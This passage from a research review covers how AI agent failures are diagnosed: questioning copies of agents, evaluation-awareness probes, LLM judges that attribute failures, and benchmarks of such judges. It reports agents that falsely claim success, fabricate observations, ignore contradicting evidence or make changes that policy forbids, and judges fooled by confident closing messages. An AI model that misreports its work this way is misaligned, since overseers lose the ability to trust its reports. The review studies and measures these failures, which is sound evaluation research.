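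The format of a question may matter too. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained an activation probe to tell benchmark questions from ordinary chat in a model with eight billion parameters. When she rewrote ordinary requests in benchmark formats, such as multiple choice, the probe labelled 94.5% of them as tests. Rewriting them in a formal tone had almost no effect. This suggests the probe had largely learned to detect format, and the model itself may not have treated the requests as tests. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) suggests that format matters less in larger models. Still, an investigator loses little by wording her questions like the rest of the task rather than like an exam.

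### Controls

The investigator can first ask a copy an open question, such as what in the history bears on whether the folder is safe to delete. If the copy mentions the failed backup in its answer, the agent is more likely to have been using that fact than if the copy mentions it only when asked about last night. The open question still gives a hint, though a weaker one, because it prompts the copy to think about safety.

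A decoy is a question about a problem that never occurred, such as whether the disk check failed when the log shows it passed. Copies that wrongly say "yes" are probably responding to the question's suggestion of trouble. Mixing decoys with real questions also lets an evaluator calculate d′ and c, as in QASA.

Wang and colleagues' empty-history control shows how far the wording alone favours an answer. McGuinness similarly asked outsiders to guess which of his statements were true. A stricter control keeps the history and removes only the log line. If copies of the agent still say the backup failed, their answer doesn't depend on that line. If their answer changes, the copies were using the line, but the original agent may not have been. To test that, the investigator has to rerun the agent itself without the line and see whether it acts differently.

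**Agreement with activations.** Activations from the original run can't contain anything that the question prompted, so it is valuable when they agree with the copy's answer. Disagreement is harder to interpret. For 15 grid positions, Okcu and colleagues' model correctly answered every question about which neighbouring squares were walls, while activation probes were right between 73% and 100% of the time, depending on the direction. The questions may have prompted the model to look again, or the probes may have missed information that the model was using.

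Activation methods also need checking. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) separated tests from ordinary prompts using the activations of all six models it examined. But a classifier can do this by recognising the kind of prompt, which doesn't show whether the model noticed that a particular prompt was a test. Donnelly and colleagues tried to measure whether a model noticed by training it to print a section sign (§) whenever it recognised a test, without mentioning tests in its reasoning. None of the three families of activation methods they tried could reliably predict the sign, though the methods may have been at a disadvantage because they were built on the model before this training. When Devbunova trained her probe on both kinds of prompt in both formats, its false alarm rate on rewritten requests fell from 94.5% to 7.2%.

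In a newer method, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe an activation in English and another to reconstruct the activation from the description (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). In one case, a model ignored a rigged tool's output and repeated its earlier answer. The descriptions indicated that the model was relying on that earlier answer, and a separate analysis of its internal steps confirmed this.

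That is nearly the diagnosis an investigator of false cues wants, but the separate confirmation matters because, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report, the descriptions sometimes include false details. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, add that a description can contain enough information to reconstruct an activation while being wrong about what the activation does. For example, "believes the backup is complete" might correctly pick out an activation that only registers the word "complete" on the page.

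If an agent's answers reflect what guides it, they should help **predict its next action**. Suppose an investigator saves 100 runs just before step 10, questions a copy of each, and then lets the originals continue. The figures below are invented.

| Copy's answer | Runs | Deletions if answers track the agent's choice | Deletions if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| A complete backup exists | 50 | 46 | 44 |
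| No complete backup exists | 50 | 4 | 43 |

The last column may mean that the originals overlooked a fact their copies worked out, or that they knew it and deleted the recordings anyway. A belief correction test on the 43 deletions in the bottom row can help distinguish these explanations, because stating the fact should stop most of the deletions only if the agents had overlooked it.

This control also measures the link to performance, which researchers can't carry over from studies of pilots and drivers. Okcu and colleagues give one early estimate. They tried to predict whether a model that favoured a good move would switch to a bad one within its next three sentences of reasoning. A forecast based on the model's behaviour scored 0.273, where 1 would be perfect, and adding its answers about the grid raised the score to 0.334. The answers therefore added a little information about coming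 errors, but the estimate comes from one small model in one maze with no false cues. Anyone who repeats the test with false cues should decide beforehand which question bears on which action, to avoid repeating the dispute over Endsley's correlations.

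## Attributing failures from the finished transcript

Questioning copies of an agent requires saved prompts and many extra calls to the model. The more common approach, failure attribution, requires only the finished transcript. A second language model, the LLM judge, reads the transcript to find where the run went wrong. Researchers usually score a judge by how often it picks the same step as human experts do.

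### The decisive step

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, gave the task its usual definition. Let Z(τ) be 1 if the trajectory τ ended in failure and 0 if it succeeded. Take a mistake at step t, replace it with a correct action, leave the earlier steps alone, and let the later steps change to fit. Call the result τ′. The mistake is decisive if

Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0.

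If a run contains several decisive mistakes, the earliest one is the decisive step. When several agents work together, the judge must also name the agent that acted at that step.

The definition resembles the belief correction test, except that it changes the agent's action instead of its information. To apply it, Zhang and colleagues had three experts read the transcripts and judge which correction would have made each run succeed. They did not rerun anything.

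In the backup case, the agent's first mistake was at step 3 if it overlooked the log line, or at step 9 if it noticed the line but then trusted the status page. The transcript alone may not show which happened.

### Three ways to read a transcript

Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 failed attempts to answer questions that require web research or work with files. In 126 of them, which last at most ten steps, an algorithm had assembled a team of agents for the question. The other 58, which last up to 130 steps, come from Magentic-One, a hand-built system in which an orchestrator directs agents that browse the web, read files and run code.

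The researchers tried three strategies:

- **All at once.** The judge reads the whole transcript and names the agent and the step.
- **Step by step.** The judge reads one more step at a time and stops at the first one it considers a mistake.
- **Binary search.** The judge decides which half of the transcript contains the mistake, then divides that half again, until one step remains.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers when GPT-4o was the judge and did not know the right answer to the original question.

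| Strategy | Short runs: agent | Short runs: step | Long runs: agent | Long runs: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1 | 19.1 | 12.0 | 4.2 |
| All at once | 51.1 | 13.5 | 53.4 | 3.5 |
| Step by step | 26.0 | 15.3 | 32.8 | 8.8 |
| Binary search | 30.1 | 16.6 | 36.2 | 6.9 |

On the short runs, a random guess found the right step more often than any of the three strategies. Giving the step-by-step strategy the correct answer to the question raised its score on the short runs to 25.5%, but did not help on the long runs. In the longest transcripts, which had 93 steps or more, all three strategies found almost none of the right steps.

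Reading the whole transcript at once worked best for naming the agent at fault, probably because the judge could compare what all the agents did. Reading it in order was usually better for finding the step where the mistake happened, but the judge had to decide whether something was a mistake before seeing whether it mattered.

### Results in 2026

Newer models do much better with simple prompts. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested several on Who&When. The table compares the models' step accuracy with the best 2025 figures above and with EMFA, a more elaborate method that uses GPT-4o.

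| Judge | Short runs: step (%) | Long runs: step (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, best simple strategy (2025) | 16.6 | 8.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 52.4 | 35.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 50.8 | 35.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.0 | 39.3 |
| EMFA with GPT-4o | 50.0 | 32.8 |

The percentages from Zheng and colleagues are consistent with a test set of 63 short runs and 28 long ones. Opus 4.8's lead over the other two models on long runs is therefore a single run. Opus 5 named the right agent in 82% of the long runs, often without finding the step where the error occurred. Newer models may score higher.

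#### Following an error through the run

Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, designed EMFA to separate the original mistake from later steps that only repeat it. It works in five stages:

1. It finds the step where the failure becomes visible, usually the wrong final answer.
2. It maps which steps used information from which earlier steps.
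3. It traces that information back from the final answer, then goes forward again and marks where an error entered, spread or was corrected. It also looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress.
4. It selects up to four candidate steps.
5. It asks the model whether repairing each candidate would have saved the run, and picks one.

Without the tracing, EMFA's accuracy on long runs fell from 32.8% to 1.7%. Asking the model to pick candidates directly gave 19.0%. But EMFA beat the best earlier method on those runs by only 3.45 percentage points, or two runs out of 58. It also did worse with three newer models than with GPT-4o, so some of its rules and prompts may suit GPT-4o in particular.

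Tracing back from the outcome can miss information that nobody used. The backup agent's deletion depended on the status page, so the trace would lead there. If the agent ignored the log line, nothing would link that line to the deletion. EMFA checks for some required actions that an agent left out, but reading a log more carefully may not be explicitly required.

#### What a small judge encodes

Zheng and colleagues also asked whether poor judges lack the ability to find the mistake or have it but fail to use it. They trained activation probes on seven small open models to score every step in a transcript, and took the highest-scoring step as the probe's answer. Qwen 7B found the right step in 14.3% of the short runs with the best prompt, while the probe found it in 47.6%.

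They then tried to make the models use this information. Attention heads are small components that control which earlier text a model draws on, and they looked for heads that concentrated on the mistaken step. They used the step these heads favoured to adjust other heads that help produce the answer. This "grafting" raised the accuracy of the smallest model, Qwen 0.5B, from 23.8% to 38.1% on short runs.

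Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models' internal states contain more information about a failure than their answers do. The probe results are weaker evidence for this than they appear, because the probes were trained on labelled runs from the same benchmark and the prompted models were not. A probe could learn where annotators tend to place the decisive step, or which agents they tend to blame, without identifying the error. Grafting is better evidence because it changes the model's own answer, though the researchers also used labelled runs to choose the heads.

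### Checking for contradictions first

A judge that has to find one mistake among a hundred steps may do better if a program first marks the suspicious steps. *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal et al., 2026) tested this on 170 failed runs. It uses the tool descriptions, any rules for the task and the steps so far to write constraints, which are conditions that a sound run should meet. It checks some constraints by running code and others with a language model, then gives the judge a list of violations with the evidence for each.

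In one example, a shop's agent says that 11 T-shirt options are available. AgentRx writes a constraint that counts the options in the tool's output and finds that the agent was wrong.

The next table shows how often GPT-5 found the right step alone and with the best version of AgentRx.

| Failed runs | Judge alone (%) | Best version of AgentRx (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Retail customer service (39) | 29.9 | 42.7 |
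| Cloud-service incidents (42) | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| Magentic-One (44) | 32.6 | 36.4 |
| Mixed runs from earlier collections (45) | 51.9 | 61.5 |

Barke and colleagues report an average improvement of 75% over prior work, an adapted Who&When method. Compared with the same judge without extra evidence, the improvement is between 2 and 13 percentage points. On the cloud incidents, where a typical run has only three steps, the best version used a checklist of failure types but no constraint violations. In one version, the constraints raised the price of a diagnosis from $0.05 to $0.18.

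A constraint like the T-shirt one would catch an agent that misread "Backup failed" as "complete", but not the agent in the backup case, which reported the status page correctly. To catch that agent, AgentRx would need a constraint that compares the page with the earlier log. AgentRx can write constraints from earlier tool outputs, but the model writing them would first have to notice the log line that the agent may have missed.

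Violations can also distract the judge. In one Magentic-One run, the orchestrator wrongly assumed that a PDF had downloaded and planned around it. AgentRx drew attention to a content filter that blocked the run much later, and the judge blamed the filter.

*Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system, AgentScope. It turns the transcript into a graph that records each step's purpose, its action and the steps it depends on. A language model checks the graph for ten types of failure, such as a tool call that doesn't fit the purpose stated just before it. The system keeps all the failures it finds and chooses the most important one only at the end.

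With GPT-4o, AgentScope found the exact labelled step in 28.6% of Who&When's short runs, against 16.7% for the better of two simple strategies. With GPT-5.1, AgentScope and the step-by-step strategy both scored 25.4%. Bi and colleagues also report accuracies as high as 77.8%, but these count as correct any answer within three steps of the labelled one, a window that can cover seven steps in runs of at most ten.

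### Fuller records and new tests

No reader can reliably diagnose a failure from a transcript that omits the evidence of its cause. Who&When records what the agents wrote but omits inputs such as their prompts and the messages they received. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate that these omissions make reliable attribution impossible in at least 21% of Who&When's runs. They built TraceElephant, a set of 220 failed runs from three systems, with complete inputs, tool records and descriptions of how each system works.

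Their judge could search these records and had the right answer to the original task. It found the decisive step in 30% of runs when it had the full records and in 17% when it lacked the inputs and system descriptions. Its accuracy in naming the responsible agent fell from 66% to 54%. An investigator of false cues also needs the inputs because, without them, she can't tell whether the agent could have recognized that the cue was false.

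TraceElephant also lets the judge restart a system from a suspected step, make a change, and see what happens. This raised step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3% when the judge was given the right answer, and from 26.1% to 27.6% when it was not. The improvement is small, perhaps because rerunning can only test steps the judge has already flagged.

*ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses new runs to test the explanation instead of the step. Suppose an agent calculates a total but never saves the report. ProbeAgent proposes a cause, such as stopping once the calculation is done. It then gives the same agent new "sibling" tasks, which keep the condition thought to trigger the error but change the subject, the data or the file format. If the explanation describes a habit, the error should recur.

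ProbeAgent reached this stage with 119 explanations:

| Outcome in sibling tasks | Explanations |
|---|---|
| The error recurred in at least two thirds of them | 20 |
| The error recurred in fewer than two thirds | 26 |
| The error never recurred | 48 |
| Fewer than three sibling tasks, so no verdict | 25 |

Among the 94 explanations with enough tests, about half described an error that never recurred. Some may still be right about the original run, since an agent can make a mistake once. Others may be a judge's plausible stories about a single transcript. ProbeAgent can't distinguish these cases, and it relies on a language model to decide whether two errors are the same. Still, it offers a way to avoid the circular reasoning that Flach criticised, because each explanation implies a prediction that can turn out to be wrong.

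The tests have to be built carefully. A reviewing model rejected 638 candidate tasks that had passed automatic checks, most often because an agent could get full marks by taking a shortcut.

For the backup case, an investigator could build similar tasks in which an early record contradicts a later, stale status message about a payment, a delivery or a software update. If the agent trusted the later message every time, her explanation would have much stronger support than the backup transcript alone provides.

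### Categories for misread and ignored evidence

Judges often have to classify a failure as well as locate it. They can then report a problem with situation awareness only if one of the available categories covers it.

*IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail Using IT-Bench and MAST* (Sebin, Jha and colleagues, 2026) uses MAST, one of the best-known failure taxonomies. MAST has 14 failure modes in three groups, which cover system design, coordination between agents and checking of results. *AgentAtlas* (Mazaheri and Mazaheri, 2026) proposes nine types of failure. *TRACE* (Roy Chowdhury, Acikgoz and colleagues) sorts failures from about 10,000 trajectories by the ability the agent lacked.

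| Taxonomy | Nearest category for misread, ignored or misleading evidence |
|---|---|
| AgentRx | Misinterpretation of tool output |
| AgentScope | "Context miss" for overlooked information, "wrong context" for using invalid or misleading information |
| AgentAtlas | Observation failure, state or memory contamination, unsafe trust of external content |
| TRACE | Monitoring failures, with state-tracking among the skills it links to failures |
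| MAST | Loss of conversation history and incorrect verification, which cover only part of the problem |

AgentAtlas comes closest to separating the kinds of false cue. It classes a misread page as an observation failure, a stale page that distorts a later decision as contamination, and a page planted by an intruder as unsafe trust. Mazaheri and Mazaheri describe these categories as AgentRx's with small changes in wording, but several have no equivalent in AgentRx's list.

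AgentScope's two categories distinguish the failures in the backup case better than the others do. Overlooking the log line would be a context miss and relying on last week's status would be wrong context, but a judge still has to decide which happened.

Giving a judge a list of categories also makes the task easier. When Mazaheri and Mazaheri removed the list, eight models' accuracy in diagnosing short invented trajectories fell by 14 to 40 percentage points, to between 54% and 62%. Part of the drop may come from the scoring, which looked for particular words in the free-form answers.

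Labels are more informative when researchers also apply them to successful runs, which studies of accident reports usually can't do. Sebin and colleagues labelled 310 runs by agents that diagnose faults in computer systems. Step repetition appeared in over 90% of one model's successful runs, so it was often harmless. Incorrect verification was the strongest predictor of failure, because agents declared success without checking the state of the system.

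### Disagreement over the decisive step

Accuracy figures are hard to compare across benchmarks because the judge has to find something different in each one. The last column below gives the step the judge would probably have to find under each benchmark in the backup case if the agent had overlooked the log line.

| Benchmark or method | What it counts as decisive | Backup case |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When | The earliest mistake whose correction would have saved the run | Step 3 |
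| AgentRx | The first failure from which the agent does not recover | Step 3 |
| TraceElephant | The point at which failure becomes inevitable | Step 10 |
| AgentScope | The failure that best explains the outcome | Probably step 10 |

Who&When and AgentRx can mark different errors when an agent repairs an early mistake. In one Who&When run, a web-browsing agent failed, and the orchestrator recovered by giving the job to a different agent. The run became unrecoverable only later, when an agent invented a file path. Who&When marks the first error, while AgentRx marks the second. Read literally, the Who&When definition can select a repaired mistake because it allows later steps to improve when an earlier one is corrected.

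TraceElephant assigns blame by role. If one agent invents a fact and another agent is supposed to check facts, TraceElephant labels the checker's failure to catch the error as the decisive step. This is useful for deciding which part of a system to fix, but the labeled step may not be the one where the false belief began.

Experts using a single definition also disagree. The three Who&When annotators were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels before they discussed them. In TraceElephant, the annotators' initial agreement on which step caused the failure was 0.64, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A judge that disagrees with a label may therefore have made a mistake, used another definition or found a better answer. Researchers can largely avoid this problem by planting the fault themselves.

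### Ninety-five failures read again

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) examines 95 failed runs, 88 of them from Who&When. Claude, a language model, recorded where the fault in each run began, how it spread, and whether anything in the transcript contradicted it. A separate instance read each transcript in full and followed a written protocol, without using the original labels. The researchers have not measured how far human annotators would agree with Claude's annotations.

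The fault typically began early, about a fifth of the way through a Who&When run. Claude's starting point for the fault matched the labelled decisive step in 40 of the 88 runs. It came earlier in 37, usually because a plan or a list of facts already contained the wrong assumption and the labelled step only acted on it. It came later in the remaining 11, mostly because the agents had repaired the labelled mistake.

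In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), evidence contradicting the error appeared in the transcript before the run failed. In 88% of those runs, no agent acted on the evidence. Agents never mentioned it in 41 runs, and in 19 they acknowledged it and carried on. In one case, a checking agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

These figures suggest that overlooked log lines like the one in the backup case are common among failures. They don't show that ignoring evidence caused the failures, because Wang and colleagues did not read successful runs, where agents may ignore just as much evidence. Claude also knew that every run had failed, so hindsight may have biased its reading. And agents may have considered evidence they never mentioned.

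An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response fully removed the error. Typically, the orchestrator noticed that the agents were repeating themselves and made a new plan based on the same false belief. Restoring the agents to an earlier state would have been enough in only 35 runs, since in most of the others they would have started again with the same faulty plan or instructions.

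#### Crashes labelled as agents' mistakes

Wang and colleagues also found a problem in the benchmark without relying on Claude's judgement. A text search of the raw logs showed that 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs (45%) ended when a model provider's content filter blocked the orchestrator. In 25 of these, the harness printed a final answer that no agent had written. The Who&When labels attribute the failure to an agent other than the orchestrator in 21 of those 25 runs, most often the web-browsing agent.

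The labels may still be right, because an earlier mistake could already have ruined the run. But nobody can tell from the transcript whether the agents would have recovered if the filter had not stopped them. Anyone who uses these runs to test a judge should at least report them separately.

#### Fault kinds and the levels of SA

Wang and colleagues classified each fault by how it began. Their categories overlap with Endsley's three levels but don't match them.

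| Kind of fault | Runs | Definition | Relation to SA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | 40 (42%) | The choice was wrong although the information was adequate | Could be an error at any level, or a bad decision despite good SA |
| Fabrication | 25 (26%) | An agent asserted something it had not observed | Often a false belief at Level 1 or 2, but the agent may not have relied on the claim |
| Integration | 10 (11%) | An agent misread or dropped an observation in its input | Level 1 if it never took in the observation, Level 2 if it misunderstood it |
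| Other | 20 (21%) | Faults in instructions, tools, the environment or handovers between agents | Mostly problems with the information supplied |

Most of the SA errors that Endsley found in airline accidents were at Level 1. The 11% for integration doesn't show that agents rarely misperceive things, because "adequate information" means only that the facts were in the agent's input, whether or not the agent took them in. If an agent overlooked the log line and deleted the recordings, an annotator could put the failure under "integration" if they think it dropped the line, or under "decision" if they think it chose badly.

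The share of misread observations also depends on who classifies the failures. Barke and colleagues put 34% of their Magentic-One failures, from the same benchmark, under misinterpretation of tool output. Differences in samples and categories may account for much of the gap. Wang and colleagues say that the kind of fault was among the hardest things to label, and they expect a human check to change some of their classifications.

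Questioning a copy of the agent would be most useful for failures in the large "decision" category, because the answers could help separate false beliefs from bad choices.

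## Checks of LLM judges against known faults

Benchmarks for finding the decisive step start with runs already known to have failed. In ordinary use, nobody has separated the failed runs from the successful ones, so a judge has to detect that something went wrong before it can find where. Researchers test this ability by comparing the judge's verdicts with a more trusted reference.

| Reference | How it works | What it can miss |
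|---|---|---|
| Human labels | People read the run and grade it | Anything the record hides from people and judge alike |
| Database state | A program compares the final records with the correct ones | A correct result reached by a forbidden route |
| Inserted faults | Researchers alter one step of a correct run | Kinds of fault they did not think to insert |

People don't always agree on whether a run succeeded. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), pairs of annotators gave phone agents the same verdict 88.4% of the time. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) gave three experts the same information as the judge, including a list of changes to the database. This makes the comparison fair, but it can't reveal errors that the shared information causes in both the experts' verdicts and the judge's.

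*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) pairs correct runs by a clinical agent with copies containing one inserted error. It also includes harmless edits, which show whether the judge flags runs just because they were edited.

### Failed runs with confident endings

The backup agent ends by telling the engineer that the recordings are safe. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, calls this "false success", where an agent reports that it has finished but the database shows that it hasn't. Advani examined 9,876 runs from tau2-bench, a customer service simulation. Of the 1,730 failures, 616 (36%) were false successes.

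Five models then judged about 300 of the runs under various prompts. They were scored by AUROC, the probability that a judge rates a random false success as more likely to have failed than a random real success. Guessing gives 0.5. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, scoring 0.58 on full transcripts and 0.64 without the agent's closing message. It scored 0.63 when given the full task specification.

Confident language influenced the judges. Three of them scored runs with confident endings 0.27 to 0.36 higher for completeness, on a scale from 0 to 1, than runs in which the agent admitted failure, regardless of the outcome. But deleting the closing message helped only a little, so confident endings can't be the whole problem.

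Some of Advani's other figures make judges look worse than they are. A simple classifier based on word frequencies found 72% of false successes by flagging 10% of runs, while the best judge found 13%. But nearly half the runs in the judge's sample were false successes, so flagging 10% could have found at most about 21% of them. In the classifier's data, only about 7% of runs were false successes. AUROC doesn't depend on the share of false successes, and the classifier's is still higher, at 0.83 compared with 0.64 for the judge. The classifier's AUROC drops to about 0.67 when it moves between airline and retail tasks without retraining.

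Advani also reports that judges reached only 0.54 on AppWorld. All the runs in that sample had failed, and the comparison was between agents that claimed success and agents that admitted failure. A perfect judge would answer that none of them completed the task, and so would score 0.5.

### Consistent verdicts that are wrong

In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) had GPT-4.1 mini judge each of 2,160 tau2-bench runs twice. The model repeated its verdict 98.2% of the time but agreed with native scoring, the benchmark's own check of the final database, only 56.2% of the time. It passed 929 of the 1,007 runs that native scoring failed. A judge's consistency is therefore little evidence that its verdicts are correct.

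Native scoring also makes mistakes. Two annotators labelled 120 of the runs, and native scoring failed nine of the 55 that they considered fully correct. But their labels confirm that the judge was too lenient. Im estimates that the judge wrongly passed about 40% of all runs and wrongly failed about 2%.

In 11 of the labelled runs, the agent made a change that company policy forbade, such as cancelling a reservation that it should have left alone. The judge passed all 11, first without seeing the policy and again after Im supplied it. The much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol passed six without the policy and none with it, but it also reported faults in some good runs. The table applies signal detection theory to Im's counts, with a bad run as the signal, so a negative c means a tendency to report faults.

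| GPT-5.6 Sol as judge | Without the policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Failed runs with a wrong decision about changing data | 34 of 53 | 51 of 53 |
| Failed runs that were fully correct | 11 of 55 | 40 of 55 |
| d′ | 1.20 | 1.17 |
| c | +0.24 | −1.19 |

The policy made the judge far stricter but no better at telling good runs from bad ones. People also find policy compliance hard to judge. The two annotators agreed on it only 74% of the time, even after meeting to align their criteria.

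A fixed rule compared whether the task called for a change with whether one occurred. It caught all 11 forbidden changes, which was guaranteed because Im used the same comparison to define them. It missed 29 of the 53 wrong decisions, mostly in cases where a change was due but the agent made the wrong one or made it at the wrong time.

### Faults that never reach the judge's input

In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) built a simulated support desk with a scripted agent that always acts correctly, then inserted one fault at a time to produce 300 faulty runs alongside 100 clean ones. One judge, a 14-billion-parameter model, saw only the customer's request and the agent's final reply.

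Four of the six kinds of fault, such as paying a refund without the required eligibility check, left the reply unchanged, so the judge received the same input for a faulty run as for the matching clean run. It flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty runs, depending on the kind of fault, and exactly the same share of the matching clean runs. The flags therefore reflected how the judge rated the replies and did not detect these faults.

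When the same model saw every step and had instructions to check each one, it flagged all 200 of those faults and none of the clean runs. But in this setup it caught only nine of the 50 invented promises or claims that Mohammadi had added to replies, and eight of those nine had the same wording. For example, it accepted a statement that the agent had cancelled a subscription, although no tool result mentioned one. Taking a majority vote of three verdicts didn't help, because most of the misses occurred in all three.

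These rates come from small models in one environment, but the point about identical inputs applies to any judge, and with false cues the whole transcript can be identical. Suppose the backup agent never opened the log, and the status page is accurate on one server but stale on another. The agent sees the same words, takes the same actions and sends the same closing message on both. A judge that reads only the transcript has no basis for giving the two runs different verdicts, although the run with the stale page destroyed the only recordings. It can criticise the agent for not looking inside the backup folder, but that criticism applies equally to both runs.

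A stronger model can't solve this, and neither can human annotators who read the same transcript, because they may agree with the judge perfectly when both are wrong.

The judge might detect the log line if it is in the transcript, even though the transcript ends with an assurance that all is well.

*STAGE-Claw* (2026) shows how text can hide an agent's failed changes. When the researchers replaced real changes to the tools' data with text simulating the expected updates, both models they tested scored higher. Agents no longer lost marks for files they had failed to create or records they had written incorrectly.

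### Giving the judge the true state

One remedy is to give the judge evidence from outside the transcript. *Self-Designed Evaluators and Warm Memory for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) rebuilds the environment after each attempt, looks up the relevant records and passes them to the judge. If the lookup fails, the judge gives a neutral score.

Giving judges selected facts about the state instead of images can help them a great deal. In *Towards Reliable VLM Judges* (2026), judges had to identify an agent's task and objective and decide whether it had succeeded. GPT-5.4 got all three right in 32% of cases from images and in 82% from selected facts. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 35% to about 90%. Some of that gain came from identifying the task, not from better verdicts. The gain for GPT-5.4 is also uncertain, because it could be zero under the more cautious analysis, which allows for differences between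 the nine environments.

*Claw-Eval* (2026) found no such benefit. A judge given the full transcript missed 12 of 27 safety violations. When also given the complete server logs, it missed the same 12 and raised two more false alarms. The other judges probably benefited because they received a few chosen facts, whereas this one had to search a long record. The benchmark now uses a fixed check for every criterion that its developers can write as a rule, and the judge assesses the rest.

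Shortening the evidence carelessly is also risky. In another part of Im's study, a model checked the agent's proposed changes using shortened tool results. It repeatedly rejected a legitimate change to an order because it couldn't confirm the order's status, which began at character 950 of a result that the software had cut off at character 800.

The judge in the backup case needs one fact, which comes from opening the backup folder. A fresh copy of the status page would only repeat the false cue.

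### Suspicions that went nowhere

Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an assistant that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. Human reviewers found nine recurring problems in one batch of conversations, and the automated quality gate had caught two of them. In a batch of 100 conversations, the gate caught none of the 23 defects that reviewers confirmed. Zhang and colleagues say it did worst on faults that span several turns. For example, a customer asks for a total, then asks about caffeine, then says "confirm my order", and the assistant loses track of which order the customer means.

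But these figures don't measure what the judge noticed, because the gate didn't use the judge's scores. It failed a conversation only if the assistant stopped responding or broke a fixed rule. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge noted a suspected bug in 125. Of these notes, 114 concerned the cart or order confirmation, and the judge filed 113 of those under "brand voice" because its form had no suitable category.

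Zhang and colleagues didn't check the notes against confirmed defects, so the notes aren't evidence of good detection either. When two people independently labelled 80 conversations, one found defects in 15 and the other in nine, so a judge that flags a possible bug in more than half of all conversations is probably raising many false alarms.

### Where judges agree with people

Judges do much better when they have specific questions and can see the finished work. In *SkillForgeBench*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.5 narrow pass-or-fail criteria that two experts had refined, and let it inspect both the trajectory and the final files. Across 941 decisions on 50 tasks, the judge agreed with human judgments about 96% of the time, with a κ of about 0.90 (κ corrects agreement for chance and has a maximum of 1). Two runs of the judge disagreed with each other about as often as either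 disagreed with the human.

Agreement varies across other studies. The judge in *iPrefBench* (2026) agreed with annotators on 95.7% of criteria for phone agents (κ = 0.89), while agreement was 86% (κ = 0.69) for the judge in *iOSWorld* (2026). *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) reports a κ of 0.84 to 0.92 for judges with grading notes for each subgoal, but it counted ambiguous cases as agreement.

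A judge that agrees with people on most decisions can still disagree with them at least once in many runs. If a judge disagrees with people on 3.6% of decisions and its errors are independent, 28% of runs with nine criteria will contain at least one disagreement. Scores also depend on which model is the judge. When Li and colleagues replaced GPT-5.5 with Claude Sonnet 5.5, the share of tasks on which one agent met every completion criterion fell from 52% to 30%, but the ranking of the three agents didn't change.

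These results differ from the poor ones in several ways, including the question the judge was asked. It is easier to judge whether a report contains a required table than whether the agent succeeded. Mohammadi isolated the effect of the question by showing the same model every step but asking only about the reply. The model then flagged faults that left the reply unchanged at a rate 69 percentage points above its rate on clean runs, compared with 100 points when it checked each step. The questions have to suit the task, though, since Advani's generic five-point checklist didn't improve Sonnet 4.5's score.

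Stronger models and access to the final files probably also helped, but no study here varied all these factors together. The best results also come from comparing judges with human labels, so they are least informative about evidence that misleads both people and judges.

Even strong judges given specific questions can be poor at recognizing when a subgoal was impossible. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared judges with more than 67,000 human labels on computer tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol was right about whether a subgoal was complete 94.1% of the time, close to a human reviewer's 95.6%. It scored only 61.9 out of 100 on whether a subgoal was possible, compared with the reviewer's 91.6, and more reasoning tended to make it worse. It called 5.1% of steps infeasible, while the annotators called 15.3% infeasible. A judge that overestimates what was possible may fault an agent for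 missing an option that did not exist.

### Why error rates don't transfer between agents

An evaluator who knows a judge's error rates can correct its scores. Let p be the share of runs the judge passes, s the share of real successes it passes, and t the share of real failures it fails. The usual estimate of the true success rate is

(p + t − 1) / (s + t − 1).

Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, show that this can give very inaccurate results if the evaluator measures s and t on one agent's runs and applies them to another's. The judge's accuracy may depend on the kind of run, and different agents produce different kinds of runs. They cite an earlier analysis in which three judges recognised 84% to 88% of successes among the shortest third of web-agent runs, but only 18% to 48% among the longest.

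In an invented example, two agents each succeed in 60% of their runs, but the first agent's runs are short and the second's are long. The judge passes 85% of successful short runs and 35% of successful long ones, and it rejects 90% of failed runs of either length. It therefore passes 55% of the first agent's runs and 25% of the second's. With the error rates from the short runs, the formula correctly gives a success rate of 60% for the first agent but only 20% for the second.

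Ameur and colleagues tested the formula on a partly simulated benchmark with four agents. The formula never recovered the correct ranking in 250 repetitions, even with exact error rates for the calibration runs. Having people label a random sample of runs cut the largest bias from 24.5 percentage points to less than 0.3.

Agents differ in how often their failures are false successes. In Advani's data, false successes made up 13% of GPT-5.2's failures and 79% of Qwen3-Max-Thinking's, so a judge easily swayed by confident endings would overrate Qwen3-Max-Thinking more. If false cues are the concern, the people labelling the sample also need to check the actual state, because the transcript could mislead them too.

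## One failure diagnosed by both methods

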